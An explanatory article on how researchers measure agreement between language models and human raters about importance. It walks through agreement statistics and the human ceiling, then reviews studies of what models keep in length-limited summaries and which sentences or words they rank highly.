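# How far language models agree with people about what is important

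## How models and people are compared on importance

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now shorten documents, sort messages, pick out news stories and advise people on whether a symptom can wait. These tasks depend on judging importance, meaning how much an item matters to whoever is judging it. Researchers in medicine, journalism, political science and computational linguistics have therefore begun to test whether the models' judgments match those of people. They usually ask a model and human raters the same question about each item in a set, then compute how closely the answers match. The human answers serve as the reference standard, which the study treats as correct. Some studies instead use an outcome as the standard, such as whether a patient turned out to need intensive care.

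A result such as a correlation of 0.5 could be poor or close to the best that any rater can do. This depends on the question the raters answered, the format of their answers, the statistic the researchers chose, and how much the people agreed with one another.

### Importance, salience and the question put to the rater

In *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, the political scientists Benoit and Laver distinguish importance from salience. Surveys usually measure importance in absolute terms, so a respondent can call health, schools and defence all "very important" without contradiction. Salience is the importance of one item relative to the others in a fixed set, so a rater who moves one item up has to move something else down.

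Salience is harder to measure than position because an issue's share depends on which other issues are on the list. A researcher can establish where a party stands on immigration without knowing where it stands on tax, a property that Benoit and Laver call measurement separability and that salience shares lack. Suppose a rater divides a total of 1.0 among three issues as 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If the researcher adds a fourth issue and the rater gives it 0.20, the first three have to fit into 0.80, perhaps as 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. Each has dropped by a fifth, although the rater has not changed their mind about any of them. Their order stays the same, at least if adding an option does not make people reverse their earlier preferences, an assumption that Benoit and Laver make explicit. So when two studies use different lists, researchers can compare the order of the issues that appear on both,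 but not their shares.

Ratings also depend on which kind of importance the rater has in mind, such as medical urgency, newsworthiness or political priority. A heart attack in a 60-year-old stranger would rank near the top of any triage scale but would not be reported in the local paper. A plan to change how hospitals are funded might be the main story on the front page and a party's top priority, though nobody has to act on it within the hour.

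Urgency is how much worse things will get if help comes late. Many hospitals rate it with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). These ratings are absolute in the sense above, since ten patients can all be at level 2 on the same evening. Newsworthiness is how much journalists think an event or document merits coverage, which depends on the audience, what readers already know and what else happened that day. Political priority is how someone divides limited effort. Benoit and Laver describe politicians as having a finite amount of time and effort to spread across issues, which makes priority relative. A rater who is asked only how "important" something is has to choose among these meanings, and two raters who choose differently will disagree even if they otherwise hold the same views. For the same reason, a model that agrees with nurses on urgency may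 not agree with editors on newsworthiness.

Finally, raters may give their own view or estimate someone else's. They estimate someone else's view when they rate what a party cares about or decide what belongs in a summary for a reader with particular needs.

### Ways of eliciting a judgment

Most studies measure stated importance, which is the rating or rank that a person or model gives when asked how important something is. Benoit and Laver asked a model in four formats how much weight a party's manifesto gives to each issue, and their prompts show how the formats differ.

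The simplest method is a rating scale. One version ran from 0, for an issue that is absent or irrelevant, through 5, for one that the text discusses but does not treat as central, to 10, for a top priority. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of summarization, used a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that the rater would leave the information out of a summary and 5 meant that it would be among the first things they included. Defining the levels this way helps raters who agree about an item's importance give it the same number. Rating scales also allow ties, so raters who find everything important can give most items high scores. The summarization study tried to prevent this by telling models that they could not give every question a 5, which in effect brings an absolute scale closer to a measure of salience.

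A ranking removes the crowding because it allows no ties. But it doesn't show how far apart the items are in importance. The first and second may be almost equal or very different.

In pairwise choice, the rater sees two items at a time and picks the more important one. A set of *n* items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six issues need 15 choices and 20 issues need 190. Researchers can score each item by the share of its comparisons that it wins, or fit a Plackett–Luce model, which assumes that each item has a hidden weight and that item *i* beats item *j* with probability wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ). An item of weight 0.4 should then beat one of weight 0.1 four times in five. Researchers fit the model by looking for the weights that make the observed wins most probable. However, a single choice doesn't show how much more important the winner is. Benoit and Laver point out that an issue with a salience of 0.20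 beats one of 0.19 just as decisively as 0.40 beats 0.01.

The last of the four formats is an importance budget, a fixed total that the rater must divide among the items. The prompt asked for weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. A budget records both the order of the items and how far apart they are in importance, and it permits ties. The choice of items matters most in this format, for the reason given above.

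All of these formats depend on what the rater reports. Researchers can instead infer revealed importance from what the rater does, such as laying out a newspaper's front page or writing a short summary. In *Behavioral Analysis*, models summarized the same documents in at most 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a model with little room drops the least important information first. To score a topic, the researchers phrased it as a question, took the answer from the full document, broke that answer into small factual claims, and computed the fraction of those claims that the summary still supported. A topic whose claims are still supported at 10 words counts as more salient than one that appears only at 200.

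The inference requires the model to keep roughly to the word limit and its longer summaries to add to the shorter ones instead of replacing their content. *Behavioral Analysis* checks both. Even then, the model may keep a fact because it takes few words to state, or because summaries of that type conventionally open with it. Stated importance has its own weaknesses. For instance, a model's ratings can shift with an item's position in the list, so the same researchers shuffled their questions between runs.

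Stated and revealed importance can differ in people too. *Behavioral Analysis* cautions that its human ratings show how people perceive importance, which may not match how they would write a summary. So when a study compares what a model keeps with what people say they would keep, a low correlation could come from a difference between models and people, a difference between saying and doing, or both.

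### Statistics of agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance alone. Two raters who each call 80% of items important at random will agree on 68% of items on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each category. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the products gives pₑ. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. With pₒ at 0.80 and pₑ at 0.68, kappa is 0.375.

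Correcting for chance can mislead when one category dominates, as tends to happen with absolute ratings of importance. Suppose two raters sort 100 items. Both call the same 90 important, and each calls a different five of the remaining ten unimportant. They agree on 90% of the items, but because each uses "important" 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is about −0.05. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, the two annotators gave almost every issue a 4 or a 5 on several of their scales. The paper warns that small fluctuations in such data can change kappa greatly.

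Plain kappa also counts every mismatch as a complete failure. On a five-level scale, a 1 against a 2 costs as much as a 1 against a 5. For triage this is hard to defend: as *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* argues, it is a less severe error to label a red (most urgent) patient yellow than to label the same patient green. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the general formula, which appears in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, the credit for a pair of ratings *i* and *j* on a scale with *n* levels is

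wᵢⱼ = 1 − (|i − j| / (n − 1))ᵐ

The weights are linear when m = 1 and quadratic when m = 2. On a five-level scale, the quadratic weight is 1 − (i − j)²/16, so an exact match gets full credit, and misses by one, two, three and four levels get 0.94, 0.75, 0.44 and 0. Linear weights are stricter, giving 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0 for the same misses. In the formula for kappa, the average credit replaces pₒ, and the average credit expected by chance replaces pₑ.

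An example in Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, shows what this can do. Two raters place 30 cases on a five-level scale. (Rows are the first rater's levels, columns the second's.)

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
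| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two raters match exactly on 12 of the 30 cases (40%) and differ by one level on the other 18. Unweighted kappa is 0.259. With quadratic weights, a one-level difference earns 0.9375 credit, so the average credit is (12 + 18 × 0.9375)/30 = 0.9625. The credit expected by chance is 0.833, which gives a weighted kappa of (0.9625 − 0.833)/(1 − 0.833) = 0.775. By most conventions that is substantial agreement, even though the raters gave different answers in most cases.

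Generous credit for near misses does not alone explain the high quadratic kappa, because chance pairings get that credit too. The scale factor of 16 cancels out, so quadratic kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared miss (0.60) to the average squared miss expected by chance (2.67). The value is high because the cases spread over the whole scale, so random pairings would often miss by two or three levels. If both raters had used only levels 2 and 3, the largest possible miss would have been one level, and quadratic kappa would have equalled plain kappa.

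Warrens has a stronger objection, which is that quadratic kappa can stay the same when exact agreement rises. If one adds ten cases that both raters place at level 3, exact agreement rises from 40% to 55%, but quadratic kappa stays at 0.775. He proves that this happens whenever the scale has an odd number of levels and one rater uses the levels symmetrically (1 as often as 5, 2 as often as 4). Linear kappa rises from 0.545 to 0.593, and Warrens recommends it to anyone who wants to report a single figure. Quadratic kappa does have advantages. It can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability, and its penalties grow quickly with distance, which suits tasks where large misses are dangerous. But when Warrens later computed both versions for 20 published tables, in *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter*, the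 quadratic one was higher in 19. He adds that researchers may use lenient weights to obtain artificially high scores.

Quadratic weights also assume that the scale has equal intervals, so the step from 1 to 2 counts the same as the step from 4 to 5. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) notes that some researchers reject this assumption for human ratings. Because the formula squares the difference, it penalizes rating a patient too urgent as much as rating the patient not urgent enough. A weighted figure is safest to read next to the share of exact matches and the share within one level, as *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification* recommends for a related coefficient. In Warrens's table those shares are 40% and 100%.

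Krippendorff's alpha approaches the problem from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. Alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, so it suits studies where each rater has seen only some of the items. The researcher chooses how to count a disagreement. For unordered categories, a match counts as 0 and a mismatch as 1, and *Behavioral Analysis* uses this version to compare which claims two models include in their summaries. For ordered levels, disagreement depends on how many of the ratings lie between the two levels. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) derives this version and notes that it takes the spacing from how raters use the scale, without assuming that the steps are equal.

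Spearman's rho compares only the order. Each rater's items receive ranks, and if no items tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. (With ties, one gives the tied items their average rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.) The result runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. Rho can compare quantities on different scales, such as a rating from 1 to 5 and the fraction of claims that survive in a summary. The price is that it misses any difference in level. If one rater gives three patients 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, rho is a perfect 1, while quadratic kappa is 0.25 and exact agreement is zero. Rho also gives the top of the list no special weight. With six items, swapping the first two and swapping the last two both leave it at 0.94, although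 only the first swap matters to a reader who sees one item.

How much these statistics differ is easiest to see on a single set of data. The kappas below come from Warrens, and alpha and rho are calculated from his table of 30 cases.

| Statistic | Value | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.40 | Any mismatch |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | Any mismatch, relative to chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | 0.22 | Any mismatch, relative to the pooled ratings |
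| Linear weighted kappa | 0.55 | Distance between the levels |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.78 | Squared distance between the levels |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordered | 0.78 | Squared distance, with spacing taken from the data |
| Spearman's rho | 0.80 | Differences in order |

A study that reports 0.8 and a study that reports 0.3 may thus have found much the same thing.

### The human ceiling

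People disagree about importance, sometimes a great deal, which limits how closely one can expect a model to agree with human raters. This limit is called the human ceiling. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, gives a simple way to estimate it.

The theory treats each rating as the sum of two parts, X = T + E. T is the consensus value of the item, which one can think of as the average rating from a very large number of similar raters. E is the individual rater's error or idiosyncrasy. If the errors of different raters are independent, two raters can correlate only through T, and their correlation *r* equals the share of the variance in ratings that comes from T:

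r = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

A model whose ratings track T exactly has a correlation with a single human rater equal to the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of X, which is the square root of *r*. This ceiling is about 0.77 if the raters correlate with one another at 0.60, and 0.50 if they correlate at 0.25.

A model can therefore agree with people better than they agree with one another. A second person would reach only 0.60 against the first, because the second person's ratings also contain errors. A model that reaches 0.70 exceeds that figure, but this does not show that it has better judgment than the raters, since its ratings may simply be less noisy. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of how well a model tracks the consensus. For example, a correlation of 0.50 against single raters, with a ceiling of 0.77, suggests about 0.65.

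The ceiling rises if researchers average several people's ratings before making the comparison, because individual errors partly cancel. For the mean of *k* raters, the ceiling is √(kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)). With r = 0.60, averaging five raters raises it from 0.77 to 0.94, so a correlation of 0.75 would be close to the ceiling for a single rater but well below the ceiling for the average of five. The ceiling is lower for a model whose answers vary from run to run. If its repeated ratings correlate with each other at 0.80, its ceiling against a single rater falls to √(0.60 × 0.80), or 0.69.

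These figures assume that the raters' errors are unrelated to the consensus value and to one another, and roughly equal in size across raters. If all the raters share a bias, the formula treats it as part of the true value. A model trained on one rater's past answers could exceed the limit for that rater by learning that rater's idiosyncrasies. The derivation is for ordinary correlations, so it applies only approximately to Spearman's rho and does not apply to percent agreement or plain kappa. The estimate of *r* may also be unreliable, since a handful of raters judging a dozen items can produce a wide range of correlations by chance.

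The assumption that raters share a single consensus is the one most likely to fail for judgments of importance. Suppose half the raters put economic growth first and environmental protection last, and the other half do the reverse. The average correlation between raters will be near zero, and so will the ceiling, as if everyone had answered at random. A model that agrees perfectly with one half will also have an average correlation near zero with the whole group.

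## What models keep in summaries under a word limit

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Jan Trienes and colleagues compared what language models keep in short summaries with what experts say they would keep. They tested 13 models on four kinds of document, collected ratings from 18 experts, and concluded that the models' priorities correlate only weakly with human ones. But the experts' ratings also correlated weakly with one another, so the correlation between models and experts should be judged against the correlation among experts.

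### From documents to a salience map

The researchers wanted texts that people rarely summarize, so that the models would have few summaries in their training data to imitate. They took 200 abstracts of randomized controlled trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance), 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 transcripts of meetings about product design, research and politics. The trial abstracts average 290 words and the transcripts almost 11,000.

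All 13 models date from August 2024 or earlier. They range from OLMo, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and include Meta's Llama models and GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o. Each model summarized each document five times at each of five word limits: 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. Only models that accept long inputs could summarize the meetings, and the researchers left GPT-4o out of that task because of its cost.

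The researchers needed a list of topics for each kind of document to describe what the summaries contained. They showed GPT-4o sets of summaries at all five lengths and told it to write questions that summaries of each length typically answer and that most documents of the genre would also answer. Many of the questions were paraphrases of one another, so the researchers used software to turn each question into a vector (a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings) and group the vectors that were close together. They then merged some overlapping groups by hand and kept the most central question from each group. This left 21 questions for the trials, 14 for related work, 13 for astrophysics and 10 for meetings. Because the questions came from the models' summaries, the experts were not asked about any topic that every model left out.

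A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered each question from the full document, or replied that the document had no answer. It also split each answer into short factual claims, about 6.5 per answer for the trials. Another model, MiniCheck, then checked whether the summary entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the summary is. The summary's score on a question is the share of claims the summary entails, and the paper calls this score answerability.

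Averaging over all the documents that answer a question gives one number for each question and length. Trienes and colleagues call the grid of these numbers, with questions as rows and lengths as columns, a content salience map.

### One trial through the procedure

Trienes and colleagues illustrate the steps with the PEACH study, a trial of exercise-based rehabilitation for patients with chronic Chagas cardiomyopathy, a heart disease caused by a parasitic infection. The 50-word summary includes the treatment, the disease, and the finding that physical and social functioning improved in the short term but the groups no longer differed after six months.

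One of the questions asks what kind of patients took part. The answer from the full abstract splits into four claims:

- The patients had chronic Chagas cardiomyopathy.
- Their left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, was below 45%.
- They were with or without symptoms of heart failure.
- Their disease was at stage B2 or C.

The summary entails only the first of these, so it scores 1/4, or 25%. The score measures how much of the detail survives, which is a stricter test than whether the summary tells readers what kind of patients took part. Most readers would probably say that it does.

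Among the 21 final questions, the closest match asks which patient population the study is concerned with, and 97% of the abstracts answer it. Across those abstracts, GPT-4o's summaries entail 21% of the claims at 10 words, 34% at 20, 49% at 50, 70% at 100 and 88% at 200. These five numbers form one row of GPT-4o's map for trials. A few other rows show how the priorities differ:

| Question about the trial | 10 words | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
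|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main focus | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Condition | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Implications and recommendations | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Main outcome | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Patient population | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Study design | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Significant statistical results | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
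| Limitations | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Summaries include the condition and the main focus first, and mostly leave out the study design until the limit reaches 100 words. How common a topic is in the genre doesn't explain this order. Only 26% of the abstracts report side effects, but in 50-word summaries of those abstracts, GPT-4o keeps 38% of the claims about side effects. At the same length, it keeps 27% of the claims about study design, which nearly every abstract describes.

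The other document types have similar hierarchies. GPT-4o's 200-word summaries of related-work sections keep 93% of the claims about the main topic but only 20% of those identifying the earlier works cited. For meetings, GPT-4o-mini's 200-word summaries keep 76% of the claims about the main topic and 32% of those about who took part.

The better models' longer summaries mostly kept the content of their shorter ones, as the method requires. Of the claims that GPT-4o included at any length, 89% also appeared in every longer summary of the same document. The average over all models was 79%. The older of two OLMo versions reached only 64%, close to the 60% of a baseline that fills the word budget with randomly chosen text. That version also could not follow length instructions. Trienes and colleagues therefore treat the maps of OLMo, Mistral and Llama 2 as less reliable.

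### How stable the selections are

Trienes and colleagues had each model produce five sets of summaries, then compared the maps computed from each set. The order of the questions hardly changed between runs, with an average correlation of 0.98 across all models. The researchers take this as evidence that the models apply a consistent notion of importance.

The random baseline weakens that inference, because its maps correlate with each other at 0.92 even though it selects text at random. One likely reason is that abstracts repeat some facts more than others. Almost any sentence from an abstract about diabetes entails that the study concerns diabetes, but the length of the trial may appear in only one sentence. A random extract will therefore keep the condition more often than the duration, and averaging over 200 abstracts makes this pattern appear in every run. So some of the 0.98 comes from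 the documents and the averaging rather than the model's priorities.

A stricter test compares the individual claims that summaries include. Between two runs of the same model, Krippendorff's alpha for included claims was about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other documents. These values are still high, and they are better evidence of consistent selection than the 0.98. Models from the same family did not reliably agree with each other more than models from different families, but newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o-mini.

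### Stated ratings and actual selections

The researchers also asked each model to rate the importance of every question from 1 to 5, five times. If the models could report their own priorities, these ratings would put the questions in roughly the order that the summaries imply.

The models' stated importance only partly matched the importance revealed by their summaries. The correlation between the two averaged 0.33 over all models. It was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.56, and was 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for OLMo. (The paper's text gives the statistic as Spearman's rho, but the table captions give it as Pearson.) Trienes and colleagues conclude that one cannot find out what a model will keep by asking it.

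Noise in the ratings explains some of the gap between the models' ratings and their selections, but a substantial gap remains. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate from run to run at 0.73 and its selections at 0.98, so the highest expected correlation between one set of ratings and one set of selections is √(0.73 × 0.98), or about 0.85. The observed correlation is 0.56, two-thirds of that limit. For GPT-4o, the limit is 0.86 and the observed correlation is 58% of it.

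The two consistency figures are also less comparable than they look, because revealed importance is averaged over 90 to 200 documents, while stated importance comes from one pass through a list of 10 to 21 questions. Averaging five of GPT-4o's rating runs would raise their reliability from 0.76 to about 0.94, by the standard formula for pooled ratings. Its stated priorities are therefore fairly stable when averaged over several runs, but they differ from the order in its summaries.

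Some of that difference may come from how the method scores summaries. Suppose a trial's condition is one claim and its statistical results are twelve figures. A summary that names the condition and gives only the most important figure scores 1 on the condition and 1/12 on the statistics, even if the model that wrote it considered both essential. Someone who rates "statistical results" 5 out of 5 doesn't mean that the summary should include all twelve figures.

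### The experts and the human ceiling

Trienes and colleagues recruited experts through their own network to rate the questions. Three physicians rated those about trials, five astrophysicists rated those about discussion sections, and five graduate students each rated those about related work and meetings. Each expert imagined summarizing such a document for a typical reader in the field and used the same 1-to-5 scale as the models, with a sample answer next to each question. The models' instructions closely followed those for the experts.

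The table compares the main correlations from Trienes and colleagues. The ceiling is the square root of the experts' correlation with one another. The "revealed" columns use the 200-word summaries, as the paper does.

| Documents | Experts with one another | Ceiling | GPT-4o, stated | Llama 3.1 70B, revealed | Random text, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial abstracts | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
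| Related work | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B appear here because they had the highest averages for stated and revealed importance respectively.

The researchers correlated the models with individual experts, as a fair comparison requires. They describe correlating ratings pair by pair wherever a group had several, then averaging the results. Had they averaged the experts' ratings first, the mean ceiling would be about 0.82, and GPT-4o would reach only two-thirds of it. In the appendix's per-dataset table, GPT-4o's four values average to 0.53 and the experts' four to 0.37. These averages match the headline figures, which therefore give each kind of document equal weight.

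On all four kinds of document, GPT-4o's stated ratings correlate with an expert's better than another expert's do, so they do not look weakly aligned by this measure. The same is true of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, though the margin is sometimes only 0.02. GPT-4o's mean of 0.53 is about 90% of the mean ceiling. If each of its five runs entered the comparison separately, as the pairwise rule implies, noise in its ratings lowers the ceiling to about 0.51, and GPT-4o does not fall short of it. For meetings, where the experts agreed most, GPT-4o reached 0.67 against their 0.60, although Trienes and colleagues write that the correlation is weak even for documents on which people agree more.

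"Weak" describes the other models better. The average over all 13 was 0.32, slightly below the experts' 0.37, and OLMo reached 0.16. The overall summary is accurate for a typical model in the sample but not for the strongest ones, which were close to the limit.

The ceiling is uncertain. GPT-4o's 0.44 for astrophysics exceeds the ceiling of 0.40, which could not happen if the formula's assumptions held and the estimates were exact. With 13 questions, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would typically be about 0.29 above or below zero by chance. The correlations between pairs of astrophysicists varied even more, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Chance may explain some of the extra variation, but subgroups with different priorities would also produce it. The ceiling for trials is uncertain for a different reason, which is that it depends on three physicians.

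The results for revealed importance support the paper's conclusion more strongly. The best model averaged 0.35, but the average model scored 0.24, barely above the 0.22 for random text. For the trials and the related-work sections, random text scored higher than GPT-4o's summaries, which scored 0.24 on both. There were too few questions and raters for these differences to mean much in themselves, but they suggest that the scores for these two kinds of document contain little information about what the model chose.

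The models' advantage over random text was larger for longer documents, where a summary has to leave out more. A 200-word summary can hold about two-thirds of a trial abstract but less than 2% of a meeting transcript. For the meetings, the models' selections correlated with the experts at 0.51 to 0.59, compared with 0.16 for random text. The astrophysics sections fall in between in both length and the models' advantage. But the low agreement on trials is not simply an effect of a loose word limit, because a tighter limit did not raise it. The researchers tried all five lengths and several weighted averages of them, and the correlation with the experts stayed about the same for trials and astrophysics. They used 200 words because it gave the highest correlation on average.

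This also doesn't show that physicians would have written different summaries. Trienes and colleagues warn that the ratings are not a gold standard, since people may not write summaries the way they rate. The models' own ratings did not predict their summaries, and nobody tested whether the experts' ratings would have predicted the experts' summaries. Comparing GPT-4o's ratings with the experts' ratings at least compares the same kind of judgment, and agreement in that comparison comes close to the ceiling.

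### Where experts and models diverge

Trienes and colleagues list eleven questions with all three scores. The revealed scores in their list closely match GPT-4o's 200-word maps, stretched so that the question with the lowest answerability gets about 1 and the one with the highest about 5. Seven of the eleven show the range:

| Question | Revealed | Stated | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
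| Trials: results of treatment against control | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Trials: main intervention | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Trials: implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Astrophysics: broader context or field | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Astrophysics: relation to existing theories | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Astrophysics: main findings | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

For trials, the summaries and the physicians differ most on implications and on statistical results. All three physicians gave statistical results a 5, explaining that physicians look for them and that a report without them is incomplete. The model rated them 4.0 when asked, but their score based on its summaries is in the lower part of the range. The stretching exaggerates this somewhat, since a 2.5 corresponds to 69% of the claims. Still, only 24% of statistical results are kept at 50 words, compared with 74% of implications and recommendations.

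The physicians cared much less about implications. One rated them 1 and another rated them 2, both because they wanted readers to draw their own conclusions. A physician who reads GPT-4o's 50-word summary will therefore likely learn the recommendation but miss much of the statistical evidence for it. Some of this may come from overlap, because a recommendation usually restates the main result, so one sentence can count for both.

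GPT-4o's summaries of astrophysics papers reliably give the broader context by saying which field a study belongs to, but experts rated the importance of this at only 2.4 on average. That average is a poor guide because the raters disagreed about who the summary was for. Two gave a rating of 1 because they thought specialists would fill in the context themselves, while two gave a 3 and one gave a 4. A summary for a wider audience needs to include the context.

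The stated score is closer to the experts' score than the revealed score is in all seven of these cases, each time by more than half a point, and in ten of the full eleven. The researchers picked the examples, so the count is only illustrative, but the overall correlations for GPT-4o show the same pattern. Trienes and colleagues advise users to check whether a model suits their summarization task or to state their priorities in the prompt. A user who wants the p-values in a short summary should probably ask for them, even though the model would rate them as important if asked.

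### Tests with newer models

None of the 13 models is current, and no one seems to have directly replicated the study with models from 2025 or 2026. *What Matters to an LLM?*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the approach to the importance of individual words. The closest test of newer models against human readers is a preprint by Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*. Both work for Glasp, which runs a platform where people highlight passages on web pages.

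Nakayashiki and Watanabe used 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least twelve readers, and treated the most frequently marked 15% of sentences as the readers' choice. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 then ranked the sentences of each document by importance, and the researchers kept the top 20%. Readers tend to mark long sentences and ones near the start, so simply counting the marked sentences that were kept would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared each marked sentence with unmarked ones of similar length and position in the same document.

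GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the sentences that readers had marked and 19.9% of their matched neighbours. With each document weighted equally, the gap between these two rates was 0.196 for GPT-5.4 (95% interval 0.148 to 0.239) and 0.213 for Claude Opus 5. A word-counting heuristic from 1958 reached 0.088, so a good part of what readers mark is easy to predict. GPT-5.4's gap shrank under tighter limits, to 0.083 when it could keep only 5% of the sentences.

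The researchers then scored one human reader per document in the same way, against the choices of the other readers. On the 92 documents where this was possible, the human readers scored 0.182, GPT-5.4 0.184 and Claude Opus 5 0.230. The intervals overlap so much that Claude Opus 5's lead over the readers is uncertain. The human score also calls for caution because the readers were drawn at random, one per document, and 28 documents were excluded because no reader had marked enough sentences. Glasp also shows highlights on public pages, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers found no sign of this when they compared older and newer highlights, but they call the test weak.

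Nakayashiki and Watanabe note that their result seems to contradict that of Trienes and colleagues, and they leave the conflict unresolved. They mention that the human data differ, that one study asked for summaries and the other for a ranking, and that the earlier study did not control for position or length. But much of the conflict disappears if we compare only the models' stated judgments, which include rankings made on request. GPT-4o's stated judgments already matched an expert's about as well as another expert's did, and GPT-5.4 matched the crowd about as well as one of its members did.

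In the newer study, the models predicted readers' highlights better when the researchers asked which sentences were important to keep than when they asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight. The models' advantage was 0.158 with the first wording and 0.074 with the second.

The newer study cannot show whether current models still leave things they rate as important out of their summaries. Neither study had people write summaries under the same word limits as the models, so the results don't allow a like-for-like comparison of what people and models keep when space is limited.

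## Which words, entities and claims models treat as important

The experts in the previous section rated what they would keep in a summary. Several studies instead use summaries that people have already written as the reference standard. These studies also compare units smaller than topics, such as single words or the people and things a text mentions. Researchers who study factual accuracy also weight individual claims by importance, but they usually get the weights from a language model.

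### Words that survive in short summaries

In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to summarize each document in exactly 10 words, then in 20, and so on up to 100. A word's score is the share of these ten summaries that contain it. If "court" appears in all ten summaries of a news story, it scores 1.0, and a word that appears only in the two longest scores 0.2. The researchers used 3,000 news articles, 819 English messenger chats and 100 French call-centre dialogues, which gave 39,190 summaries per model and 274,330 in total.

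About half of the scores are 0.1, meaning the word appears in only one summary, and only 6–8% are 0.8 or higher. Names and words for the main event score highest. But the method counts words rather than content, and the high-scoring words Zhou and colleagues list for news include "in" as well as "court" and "palestinian". In the French dialogues, "le", "un" and "de" also often score highly, probably because they are so common in French.

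The researchers compared the models with three older methods of scoring words. One favours words near the start of the document, one counts how often each word occurs, and the third, TextRank, scores words by how they connect to other words in the text. To represent people's choices, the researchers used the words in the datasets' reference summaries. They correlated the word scores of every pair of models and methods within each document, averaged the results, and plotted them so that similar ones lie close together. The models form a cluster, the older methods lie outside it, and the human summaries fall between the models and the older methods.

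This suggests that the models' choice of words differs from people's, but the map probably exaggerates the difference. A model's score for a word depends on whether the word appears in its summaries at ten lengths, while the human score depends only on whether it appears in the reference summary. The human score therefore doesn't show whether a person would keep "court" even in a 10-word summary. Because the scales differ, the scores would not correlate perfectly even if the person and the model had the same priorities. Comparing each human summary with one model summary of the same length would be fairer.

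### What attention and hidden states predict

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether they could predict these scores from a model's internals before it starts to write. They started with attention heads, the components that control how much each word influences the model's processing of the others. For each head, they added up the attention each word received while the model read the document, then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by importance score. They measured the match with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the first ten words of the ranking, with the most weight on the top places.

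The best head in the smallest Llama model reached 0.77 on the English chats. Its correlation with the scores over all words was only 0.35, so it is much better at finding a few important words than at ordering the rest. Of the model's 512 heads, 505 reached at least 0.5, but that is a low bar, since TextRank reached 0.54 on the same task without a language model. Attention matched the importance scores less well for news articles.

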